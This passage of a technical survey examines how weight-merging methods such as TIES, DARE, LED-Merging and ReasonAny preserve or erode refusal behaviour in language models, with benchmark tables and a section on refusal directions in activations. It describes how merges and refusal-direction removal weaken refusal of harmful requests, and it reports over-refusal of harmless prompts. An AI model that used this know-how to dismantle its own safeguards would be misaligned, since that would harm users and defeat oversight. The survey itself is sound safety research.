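$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta_i]=p\cdot 0+(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta_i}{1-p}=\delta_i .$$

The price is added variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta_i)=(1-p)\frac{\delta_i^2}{(1-p)^2}-\delta_i^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta_i^2 .$$

At $p=0.9$, the standard deviation is three times the size of the change, which is a large error for a single weight. But a unit in the network adds up thousands of inputs $x_i$, and the variance of its total change is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i x_i^2\delta_i^2$. If 4,096 inputs contribute equally and in the same direction, the standard deviation is only about 5% of the total. If the contributions mostly cancel and leave a tenth of that total, it rises to about 47% of what remains.

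Yu and colleagues found that many fine-tuned models performed about as well after DARE randomly dropped 90% of their fine-tuning changes and rescaled the rest. At that rate, WizardMath-7B's internal activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals, compared with about 0.68 without rescaling. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that performance survives because whether a change is dropped doesn't depend on how it affects the loss. A biased choice of changes would shift the model in a consistent direction instead of adding noise that averages out.

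DARE also works only when the changes are small. Yu and colleagues compared a programming model with Llama-2, from which it was indirectly derived, and found that many of the changes were larger than 0.01. Dropping only 10% of the changes reduced the model's score on a coding test from 63.4% to zero. This follows from the variance formula, in which the noise grows with the size of the changes.

The formula also suggests that DARE could harm safety even though it does not favour large changes, because most of the noise in a merge comes from the longest vector. In the worked example with $p=0.9$, the noise from the mathematics vector would typically be about 44 times as long as the whole safety vector. Most of that noise may cancel in a large network, but refusal would weaken if it did not.

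### The small-change hypothesis

One possible explanation for unsafe merges is that safety depends on small weight changes, which merging discards. Refusal might rely on the small entries within a safety vector, which TIES deletes. Or the whole safety vector might be short compared with the others, in which case larger changes could outweigh it, including when TIES elects a sign for each weight.

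Hazra and colleagues ran the closest direct test of small entries. They pruned a harm vector and found that the largest 10% of entries worked about as well as the whole vector or better, so the small entries added nothing useful in that experiment. A test on a vector from ordinary safety training would be more relevant, because losing refusal and gaining it are only partly opposite changes.

Results for other skills conflict on whether small entries matter. Yadav and colleagues could discard the smallest 80%, but Yu and colleagues found that DARE usually beat keeping the largest entries, especially at high drop rates, and concluded that the small changes matter collectively. A direct test for safety would remove the smallest entries, the largest entries or a random selection from the same safety vector, and compare how often the model still refuses in each case.

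Tests of whole merges provide little evidence that TIES or DARE is especially bad for safety. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight Llama and Gemma models into specialists in instruction following, mathematics, programming, multilingual understanding and safety. The safety tests combine refusals of harmful requests with accuracy on XSTest. *CoMerge* (2026) reports how much of the safety specialist's score remained after merging, and *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) gives scores on the same four sets of safety prompts.

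| Model | Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Share of specialist's score kept | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Share of specialist's score kept | – | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety score | 42% | – | 44% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safety score | 80% | – | 78% | 79% |

The starting model mattered far more than the method. The two Llama models in the lower rows differ by more than 30 points, while the methods differ by at most about three points on any model. The larger Llama model had already had instruction and safety training, so its advantage isn't only due to size. He et al. found a similar pattern for all five skills together. Merges kept 84–107% of the specialists' average scores when they started from instruction-tuned models, and 57–93% when they started from base models.

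On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, safety also survived better than instruction following (84–91%) and mathematics (87–93%). The hypothesis predicts the opposite, but the safety vectors in such tests may not be short. He et al. trained their safety specialists on about 348,000 examples, compared with 30,000 for instruction following. A model with much lighter safety training could lose more of its safety.

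### Safety in the shared starting model

In many merges, safety training isn't in any of the task vectors. If every specialist starts from the same aligned model, refusal is already in the starting weights $\theta_0$. TIES and DARE trim only the skill vectors, but adding those vectors to $\theta_0$ can still damage refusal.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on three aligned models. They merged in a LoRA trained on harmless mathematics, using four merging methods and five coefficients, then measured ASR on 400 plainly worded harmful requests. ASR fell from 20% to as low as 9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to as low as 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues attribute most of this apparent improvement to the way their judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B was already much less safe, with an ASR of 48%, and every merge made it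 worse. The four methods' results differed by at most 3.5 points on each model, so the choice of method hardly mattered here either.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the skill vectors overlapped with a safety subspace, which they estimated by comparing each aligned model with a public copy that had its refusal direction removed. Only about 0.1% of the energy of the mathematics and programming vectors lay in this subspace. This is roughly what chance would give, since a random vector would have about 0.2% of its energy in eight directions out of 4,096.

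The low overlap did not guarantee safety. Mistral's mathematics vector had the same overlap as Qwen's but still raised ASR. A vector from a model fine-tuned to stop refusing also had an overlap of about 0.1%, and raised Qwen's ASR from 20% to 47%. The subspace reliably detected only vectors made the same way as the one that defined it.

If one of the models in a merge lacks safety training, averaging dilutes refusal. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B each with its own base model in different proportions. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base model's share increased, then levelled off near the base model's score. The base model has a task vector of zero, so averaging shrank the safety changes without deleting or outvoting them.

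### A merge in which refusal dominates

Safety training doesn't always produce the smaller vector. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one to refuse jailbreaks, using the roughly 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak, and the other to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 prompts from CARES.

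In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the classification vector (0.84–1.41 versus 0.20–0.35). The two vectors were almost perpendicular overall (cosine similarity 0.011). Choudhary and colleagues gave both models equal weight in each merge.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
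| Classification fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges kept most of the refusal training and lost most of the classification training. The SLERP result adds little independent evidence because the models' full weights pointed in such similar directions that the software used linear averaging instead.

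The merges also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model. TIES and DARE with TIES preserved nearly all of the refusal model's over-refusal, while averaging reduced it somewhat. DARE with TIES would look like the best method on a test that measured only jailbreaks.

Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as a loss of harm recognition, but the accuracy figures don't establish that. Guessing among the four grades would be right about 25% of the time if they were equally common, so a score of 0.6% suggests that the merged model rarely gave a usable grade, perhaps because it refused. It may still have distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, as Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. Asking the merged model to choose among the four grades, or training a simple classifier on its activations, would test this.

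To check whether the difference in training data caused the collapse, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

| Model, equal data | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear average | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
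| DARE with TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Classification still collapsed under averaging and TIES, so unequal amounts of data can't fully explain the collapse. DARE with TIES gave the opposite of its earlier result. The merged model recovered some classification ability but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, about the same as the original model, so it lost almost all of the effect of refusal training. This is the clearest case here of a standard merge discarding safety changes. It happened after large changes in the refusal vector had become much rarer, with the share of entries above 0.002 falling from 0.10% to 0.002%.

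The experiment supports the idea that vector size matters but doesn't prove it. The smaller dataset also made the refusal model weaker before merging, and a count of large entries doesn't show that the two vectors were equally long. Choudhary and colleagues propose scaling the vectors from the full data to equal length and merging again, which would separate the effect of size from that of training strength. They also acknowledge that they used one small model, one pair of behaviours and equal merge weights, and did not measure general abilities such as reasoning.

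Refusal may also be easier to preserve because it is a simpler behaviour. A model can refuse many different requests with a similar opening sentence, whereas grading harm requires a particular output format and finer distinctions. This would help explain why TIES kept most of the refusals but almost none of the classification, even with equal data.

### Relative size, sign conflict and sparsity

Of the three, relative size is the best-supported predictor of what survives merging. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) isolated its effect in image classifiers by training one of eight models with a learning rate ten times as high, which made that model's task vector five to seven times as long. Average accuracy after merging fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES.

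They attribute the effect to the direction of the merged vector. If two perpendicular vectors differ in length by a factor of five, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer one and only 0.20 with the shorter one. However, the sum still contains the whole shorter vector, so a low cosine doesn't mean that its effect has disappeared. Interference is a more likely problem, because even a small overlap between a very long vector and the features behind refusal could outweigh the short safety vector. The long vector's length matters to safety only if that vector affects how the model responds to harmful requests.

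In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematics models from the same base, one on worked answers and the other with reinforcement learning. The vector from worked answers was about 30 times as long, and TIES and DARE combined the two poorly. When the researchers trimmed both vectors and searched for a separate coefficient for each, their merge performed as well as or better than methods that train on both objectives. The short vector therefore contained useful changes that were lost when both vectors shared a single coefficient. Safety training with reinforcement learning could produce a similarly short vector, although this experiment did not test safety.

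Scaling the vectors to equal length does not reliably fix the problem. *Task Alignment* (2026) tried it on vision models, but it did not seem effective. Yoshida and colleagues warn that rescaling can damage a model's own skill, so they shrink the longer vector and then train the shrunken model to imitate the original. They also found that merging models trained to be less confident in their predictions did even more damage, although the vectors were not mismatched in length. Relative length is therefore only one thing worth checking before a merge.

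The overall rate of sign conflict is much less informative. Two unrelated vectors disagree in sign on about half of their entries by chance, so the 45% that Yuan and colleagues measured and called severe is slightly below chance. Which conflicts involve large entries, and which model's sign prevails in them, matter more. In Choudhary and colleagues' full-data merge, the refusal vector's sign prevailed in 73.5% of its conflicts with the classification vector. Yadav and colleagues showed how much the choice of signs can matter. When they took the signs from a model trained on all the tasks together, the average score of a TIES merge rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1.

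Sparsity reduces conflicts partly just because a deleted entry can't conflict with anything. Yuan and colleagues cut the conflict rate from 48% to 7% by keeping only the largest 10% of one vector's entries. Keeping a random 10% would have cut it to about 5%, so the lower rate doesn't show that trimming found the entries that matter.

The effect of sparsity on safety depends on whether the safety training is in the shared starting model or in one of the task vectors. If it is in the starting model, deleting most of the skill changes should help preserve it. He and colleagues found that TIES preserved the starting model's general knowledge better than DARE, but they did not test whether the same holds for refusal. If the safety training is in a task vector, trimming could remove part of it. The evidence from harm vectors suggests that keeping the largest entries would be enough to preserve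 it, but the equal-data merge with DARE and TIES shows that sparsification can erase nearly all of the added refusal.

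## Merging methods that include safety in their objective

Some merging methods use safety data during the merge, either to score candidate merges or to find the weights that refusal depends on. Averaging, TIES and DARE include no test of whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

### Safety data in the search for coefficients

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested the safety of merged models, which they believed no one had done before. They combined chat models with specialist models that had much weaker safety, and found that the merged model inherited the weakness. One merged model was less safe than any of its parents. Mistral gave safe answers to 91.6% of harmful prompts, WizardMath to 80.0% and MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics model, to 65.0%. A TIES merge of the three, with coefficients optimised for skill, gave safe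 answers to only 49.1%.

Automatic searches for merging coefficients already existed. EvoMM, an evolutionary method, tries a batch of random coefficients, scores each merged model on example data, and draws the next batch from near the best ones. Hammoud and colleagues treated safety as one more skill and added examples of it to the data. They made all the examples with language models:

1. An uncensored model writes harmful questions.
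2. Every model in the merge answers them, and a classifier picks out the refusals. One refusal per question, chosen at random, becomes the target answer. Questions that no model refuses drop out.
3. Each specialist writes questions about its own field and answers them.

This gave 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 skill examples. The search then looks for the coefficients that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\big[\log p(a\mid q)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{skill}}\big[\log p(a\mid q)\big],$$

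where $p(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the merged model gives to the target answer $a$ after question $q$. Hammoud and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, so safety counts more than three times as much as skill.

The next table compares their results with TIES to a baseline grid search, which tries many fixed settings. Accuracy is measured on science and mathematics questions in the first row, medicine and biology questions in the second, and a science reasoning test (ARC) in the third.

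| Models merged | Safe answers: grid search | Skill data only | Skill and safety data | Accuracy: grid search | Skill data only | Skill and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 72.7% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 53.7% | 52.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3, OpenBioLLM | 89.3% | 79.8% | 96.0% | 74.1% | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 76.5% | 49.1% | 76.6% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

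Adding the safety data made every merge much safer than using skill data alone, with no loss of accuracy. The Llama-3 merge came close to Llama-3's rate of 97.9% safe answers, although OpenBioLLM gave safe answers only 48.3% of the time. Both Mistral merges scored more than 13 points below Mistral.

The advantage over grid search is less certain. For every method, Hammoud and colleagues reported the merge with the highest accuracy in the specialist field, so a grid search that also measured safety might have done better. In a two-model merge there is only one task vector, from the chat model to the specialist, and the search mainly sets how far to move along it. A simple sweep over that distance with a safety test could also find a good value.

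Poor skill data also caused some of the damage. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the synthetic examples with real ones in the Llama-3 merge, the share of safe answers rose from 79.8% to 89.7% with skill data alone, and from 96.0% to 96.2% with both skill and safety data. So adding safety data raised the share by 6.5 points, down from 16.2 with the synthetic examples.

The method needs at least one well-aligned model in the merge, because the refusals come from the models being merged. It could also teach the merged model to refuse too much, and the experiments included no harmless prompts that would reveal this.

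### LED-Merging

A single coefficient per model can't protect refusal in some weights and mathematics in others, so in *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) select individual weights, which they call neurons. They start with a pretrained base model, a task vector from an instruction-tuned model that supplies the safety, and a task vector from each specialist model.

1. **Location.** For each task, score every weight in both the base model and the fine-tuned model by $I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\theta\odot\nabla_\theta L\rvert$, where $L$ is the loss on example answers. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
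2. **Election.** Keep the weights that rank in a chosen top share of both models.
3. **Disjoint merging.** Drop any weight elected for more than one task. Multiply the remaining changes by each task's coefficient and add them to the base model.

All other weights, including the contested ones, keep their base values. Since the base model has no safety training, a contested weight loses both its safety change and its mathematics change.

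The toy example from the TIES discussion shows the difference. Suppose the scores elect the weights as follows and every coefficient is 1.

| Weight | Safety change | Mathematics change | Elected for | TIES | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.020 | +0.30 | Safety | +0.16 | +0.020 |
| 2 | −0.015 | +0.25 | Mathematics | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +0.030 | −0.20 | Both | +0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.010 | +0.05 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
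| 5 | +0.002 | +0.40 | Safety | +0.40 | +0.002 |

LED-Merging keeps the small safety changes to the first and fifth weights and discards the much larger mathematics changes to those weights. It also discards the safety change to the third weight, which TIES happened to keep.

The published formula for removing contested weights contains an error. It removes weights shared by any group of two or more tasks that is smaller than the full set. With only two tasks, no such group exists, so the formula would remove nothing. Removing contested weights had a large effect in a two-model experiment, so the code presumably removes every shared weight.

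The next table gives the main results for Llama-3-8B. SORRY-Bench, like HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests, and MBPP is a set of programming problems.

| Model | ASR: HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Accuracy: GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 21.50% | 18.67% | 81.05% | 1.00% |
| Mathematics model | 42.00% | 50.60% | 79.00% | – |
| Code model | 61.25% | 90.40% | – | 33.60% |
| **Instruct + code** | | | | |
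| Task arithmetic | 38.00% | 31.11% | – | 37.8% |
| TIES | 45.00% | 46.44% | – | 41.60% |
| Model Stock | 17.25% | 12.67% | – | 47.00% |
| LED-Merging | 14.75% | 10.22% | – | 47.2% |
| **Instruct + mathematics + code** | | | | |
| Task arithmetic | 32.00% | 38.44% | 13.12% | 21.8% |
| TIES | 41.25% | 46.44% | 53.01% | 50.20% |
| Model Stock | 23.25% | 17.78% | 52.92% | 47.80% |
| LED-Merging | 20.75% | 10.44% | 52.39% | 44.6% |

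LED-Merging was far safer than TIES or task arithmetic in both merges. Model Stock came close on the code merge, with almost the same programming score and an ASR only 2.5 points higher, or ten of HarmBench's 400 prompts. Model Stock averages models in proportions set by the geometry of their weights, so it needs neither safety data nor gradients. LED-Merging had a clearer lead on SORRY-Bench in the three-way merge.

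Ma, Liu and colleagues say that LED-Merging preserves 95% of utility, and cite its 52.39% on GSM8K as an example. But the mathematics model scored 79.00%, so the merge kept only about two thirds of that accuracy. The unmerged instruct model scored 81.05% and was about as safe as the merge on HarmBench, so it would have been the better choice for someone who wanted a safe model for these problems. TIES and Model Stock lost just as much accuracy, so the loss isn't specific to LED-Merging. The merge kept more of its programming ability, scoring 36.59% on HumanEvalPack against 42.68% for the code model.

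In an experiment on Mistral-7B, removing contested weights seemed to trade mathematical skill for safety rather than preserve both. Without the removal, a merge of an instruct model and a mathematics model scored 72.93% on GSM8K, but its ASR on HarmBench was 63.00%. With it, the ASR fell to 16.00% and the GSM8K score to 50.34%. The instruct model alone had scored 50.19%, so the safer merge gained almost nothing on GSM8K from the mathematics model.

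The Mistral merge was also much safer than either parent: the instruct model had an ASR of 54.75% and the mathematics model 46.00%. It's unclear why. The merged model may refuse more, or it may just write worse answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues noticed that some of their baselines followed instructions so badly that their ASR was meaningless. An over-refusal test would help distinguish the two explanations.

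### ReasonAny

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this training often weakens their refusals. *ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) merges a reasoning model with a safety-tuned one. It also selects weights by gradient, but it uses opposite rules for the two models.

A merging method that keeps only high-scoring weights, as LED-Merging does, could discard the changes that reasoning needs. Yang, Qian and colleagues added parts of a reasoning model's task vector to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Unexpectedly, the 10% of changes at the weights with the smallest gradients were enough for a GSM8K score of 83.18%, while the changes at the weights with the largest gradients made the model collapse.

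ReasonAny uses 100 examples of reasoning and 100 of safety to measure the average size of the gradient at each weight. It selects the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients in the reasoning model and the 5% with the largest gradients in the safety model, then drops any weight on both lists. It adds the remaining changes to the base model at full size:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+m_r\odot\tau_r+m_s\odot\tau_s .$$

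The masks $m_r$ and $m_s$ keep only the selected changes, so at least 90% of the weights stay at their base values.

The next table shows results for two larger Qwen2.5 models, merged with reasoning models that DeepSeek made by distillation. AIME is a set of 30 hard competition problems.

| Model | 14B: HarmBench ASR | AIME | GSM8K | 32B: HarmBench ASR | AIME | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
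| Safety model | 6% | 20.0% | 75.7% | 4% | 23.3% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning model | 21% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 26% | 73.3% | 94.9% |
| Averaging | 10% | 13.3% | 50.6% | 6% | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 9% | 36.7% | 82.0% | 11% | 30.0% | 78.4% |
| TIES | 56% | 6.7% | 79.8% | 46% | 33.3% | 91.5% |
| DARE | 3% | 16.7% | 64.9% | 6% | 23.3% | 87.9% |
| LED-Merging | 35% | 30.0% | 76.4% | 33% | 20.0% | 69.8% |
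| ReasonAny | 3% | 46.7% | 85.4% | 4% | 56.7% | 91.5% |

At both sizes, ReasonAny was at least as safe as the safety model and reasoned better than any other merge, but it still lost some of the reasoning model's ability. It solved five fewer of the 30 AIME problems than the reasoning model at each size. Its GSM8K scores were only 1.0 and 3.4 points lower, but GSM8K is too easy for these models to show the full loss.

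The baselines may look worse than they should because Yang, Qian and colleagues ran each one at a single fixed setting, but chose ReasonAny's settings from nine combinations by comparing results on GSM8K, HarmBench and two other benchmarks. For LED-Merging, they selected 10% of the weights, while its developers recommend 10–40% for safety and 40–90% for mathematics or code. This may explain why LED-Merging was less safe than both parent models in this comparison. They tuned ReasonAny on a 7B model, so the results on larger models are a partly independent test.

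The results also seem to contain an error. Yang, Qian and colleagues repeated the 32B experiment with another reasoning model, QwQ, and reported exactly the same LED-Merging scores as in the original experiment on GSM8K, AIME and a third mathematics test. Two different merges would be very unlikely to match on all three.

In the 7B experiment, the models merged with TIES and DARE had HarmBench ASRs of 2% and 0%, but they solved fewer than 1% of the GSM8K problems. Their output had become incoherent, and the HarmBench classifier does not flag incoherent text as harmful. A search that minimised ASR alone could therefore choose a broken model, so the objective also needs a measure of skill.

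### Learning from a bad merge

*CoMerge* trains the merging coefficients with DPO on five skills, including safety. For 1,000 prompts from each specialist's training data, the preferred answer comes from the specialist and the rejected answer from a plain task arithmetic merge. The weights stay frozen, and training adjusts one coefficient for each tensor and specialist. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 289 such tensors, which gives 1,445 coefficients.

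The merged model scored 1.034 for safety and 0.995 for instruction following, on a scale where the relevant specialist scores 1. Task arithmetic scored 0.992 and 0.869, respectively. Using the rejected answers in training mainly improved instruction following. Training on the preferred answers alone gave 1.026 for safety and 0.928 for instruction following.

The gain was smaller on other models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method averaged 0.970 over all five skills, compared with 0.965 for the best other merge. On Gemma-2-2b-it, it only matched the best alternative, at 0.932.

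SubSafe-Merge, a data-free prototype in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), removes the part of a skill vector that lies in the paper's estimated safety subspace before adding the vector to an aligned model. It repairs only damage detectable in this subspace, so it doesn't help with harmless skills that weaken refusal in other ways, or with a model that was already fragile.

### Data, protected weights and tuning

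| Method | Data needed | What the data control | How the researchers chose the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and colleagues | 1,000 safety and 1,000 skill examples | One coefficient per specialist, and the settings of the merging method | Coefficients on the synthetic data, $\alpha$ by accuracy on medicine and biology |
| *LED-Merging* | Example answers for each task | Which weights to take from each model | Grid search, with a published sweep on HarmBench and GSM8K |
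| *ReasonAny* | 100 examples per task | Which weights to take from each model | GSM8K, ARC, HarmBench and a set of attack prompts |
| *CoMerge* | 1,000 prompts per specialist | One coefficient per tensor and specialist | Coefficients on the specialists' training prompts, other settings fixed in advance |

These methods all use little data, but MergeAlign needs none and still made its specialists nearly as safe as the aligned model. The methods that use data have to beat MergeAlign to justify the extra work, and none of the four experiments included it as a baseline.

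CoMerge has the cleanest tuning because it did not use the test benchmarks to choose its settings. The results reported in LED-Merging and ReasonAny are more likely to overstate performance, since both explored settings on benchmarks that also appear in their main results.

Selecting individual weights can separate skills more finely than a coefficient can, but only if the scores identify the right weights. In Llama-3-8B, Ma, Liu and colleagues found substantial overlap between the 20% of weights most important for safety and the 20% most important for mathematics or code, especially in the attention layers. A merging method must choose which change to apply to each overlapping weight, and LED-Merging applies neither.

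Of the four methods, only CoMerge loses points for refusing harmless requests, because only its safety score includes XSTest. Preserving refusal may also weaken other safety skills. Choudhary and colleagues, whose merges kept refusal but lost the ability to grade harm, suggest testing whether LED-Merging can keep both.

### Merging compared with training on mixed data

If safety data are available, one could train a single model on a mixture of safety and skill data instead of merging. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches in six languages. They started from an early version of Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and trained one copy on general data, one on safety data, and one on a mixture with 15% safety data. They merged the general and safety copies and compared the result with the copy trained on the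 mixture.

The table gives results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and for DPO. "Harm reduced" is the fall in harmful answers relative to the starting model, and "preferred" is the share of general questions on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer.

| Model | SFT: harm reduced | Preferred | DPO: harm reduced | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
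| 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Merge: averaging | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| Merge: SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| Merge: TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| Merge: DARE with TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP beat the mixture on general performance and safety after both SFT and DPO, though only slightly on safety. The paper's largest gains over the mixture on each measure came from merges that did worse than the mixture on the other. Averaging after SFT scored 8.6 points higher than the mixture on general performance but reduced harm less. TIES after DPO reduced harm by 10.4 points more than the mixture but scored 7.4 points lower on general performance.

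The 15% mixture was probably not the best available. After DPO, the model trained only on safety data beat it on both measures and reduced harm more than any merge did, so a mixture with more safety data might have matched or beaten SLERP. Aakanksha and colleagues tried several merging proportions but only one mixture as the baseline, which favours merging.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared 12 merging methods with three data-mixing methods for making a model helpful, honest and harmless. They report that their own merging method, RESM, beat data mixing by 2–5% and earlier merging methods by 1–3%. If these ranges refer to comparable averages, earlier merging methods were only slightly better than data mixing.

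RESM decomposes each task vector by SVD and gives more weight to models with more unusually large changes. It is also meant to vary the number of directions it keeps from layer to layer, based on how many changes are smaller than 0.1. But nearly all fine-tuning changes are usually that small, and when they are, the formula keeps about 80% of the directions in every layer.

*CoMerge* compares training the 1,445 merging coefficients with training all the model's weights, using the same preference pairs from all five skills. The average scores were almost the same, 0.997 for the coefficients and 0.998 for full training. Training the coefficients gave better safety (1.034 against 1.009) and took 38 GPU-minutes instead of 96, while full training gave better mathematics and programming. However, full training started from a merged model, so this doesn't show how well mixed data would work without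 a merge. A fairer test would start both approaches from the same unmerged model, give them the same examples, and search as widely over data proportions as over merging coefficients.

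## Weight changes and refusal directions in activations

The repairs in the earlier sections change a model's weights, but whether the model refuses a prompt depends on its activations, the intermediate results that the weights compute for that prompt. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that strongly influences refusal, and several recent methods use it to choose a weight change directly.

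### How researchers find a refusal direction

For each token in a prompt, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B). Each layer's attention and MLP blocks take the list as input and add their outputs to it. The values at a given layer and token are activations.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected activations on 128 harmful instructions $H$ and 128 harmless ones $B$, and subtracted one average from the other:

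$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H}a(p)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}a(p),$$

where $a(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$ at a chosen layer and token. They computed a candidate for every layer and for each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model is about to start its answer.

A difference of means reflects anything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including subject and wording. To test which candidate directions affect refusal, Arditi and colleagues intervened on the models' activations using separate prompts. They kept the candidate that influenced refusal most while changing other behaviour little. In all 13 chat models they studied, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it weakened refusal of harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of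 yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These tests show that the direction influences refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

### From a weight change to an activation change

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ receives an input $x$ and adds $Wx$ to the residual stream. After a change $\Delta W$, the output is

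$$(W+\Delta W)x = Wx+\Delta W x ,$$

so the activations change by $\Delta W x$. If $r$ is scaled to length 1, the part of this change along the refusal direction is the number $r^\top\Delta W x$. A positive value moves the activations towards refusal and a negative value moves them away.

The row vector $r^\top\Delta W$ determines which inputs are pushed towards refusal. If harmless inputs are perpendicular to it and harmful inputs are not, the weight change affects refusal only on harmful inputs. Ordinary activation steering, including the second stage of Safety Arithmetic, adds the same direction on every prompt. Contrastive weight steering can learn a more selective change because it finds $\Delta W$ by training.

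The formula is exact for one matrix with a fixed input. When an edit changes several layers, the later ones also receive different inputs, so the total activation shift is no longer the sum of the shifts from each layer's edit alone. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* establishes the link between weight changes and activation changes only to first order, and warns that it may fail for large changes.

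The simplest edit based on $r$ is $\Delta W=\alpha\,rr^\top W$, which gives

$$(W+\alpha\,rr^\top W)x = Wx+\alpha\,(r^\top Wx)\,r .$$

The edit adds $\alpha$ times whatever refusal component the output already has, and so multiplies that component by $1+\alpha$. For example, let

$$r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha=0.5 .$$

The edit multiplies the top row of $W$ by 1.5 and leaves the bottom row alone.

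| Input | Original output | Output after the edit | Effect on the refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | Rises from 2 to 3 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | Falls from −1 to −1.5 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | Stays at 0 |

If the second input came from a disguised harmful request, the edit would make refusal less likely. The third output has no refusal component for the edit to amplify. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that amplification cannot induce an absent feature.

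Amplification also multiplies the gap between the average components of harmful and harmless prompts by $1+\alpha$. This is useful if harmful prompts have positive components and harmless prompts have negative ones. If the averages are instead 2 and 1, both move towards refusal, and over-refusal may rise.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which needs only 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to estimate $r$. It changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

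$$W' = W+\alpha\,r\,\bar w^\top ,$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean of the rows of $W$. Glass and colleagues cite this method as the source of the amplification formula, but the two updates are different. The number $\bar w^\top x$ is the average of all the entries in the output $Wx$, so ROSI's push depends on that average instead of the refusal component.

With the same $r$ and $\alpha$ as in the example, an output of (0, 3) has an average of 1.5, so ROSI raises its refusal component from 0 to 0.75, while amplification would leave it at 0. But an output of (1, −4) has an average of −1.5, so ROSI would cut its refusal component from 1 to 0.25. The formula does not make the sign of the push depend on whether a request is harmful. If the average is usually positive, ROSI works much like a constant push towards refusal.

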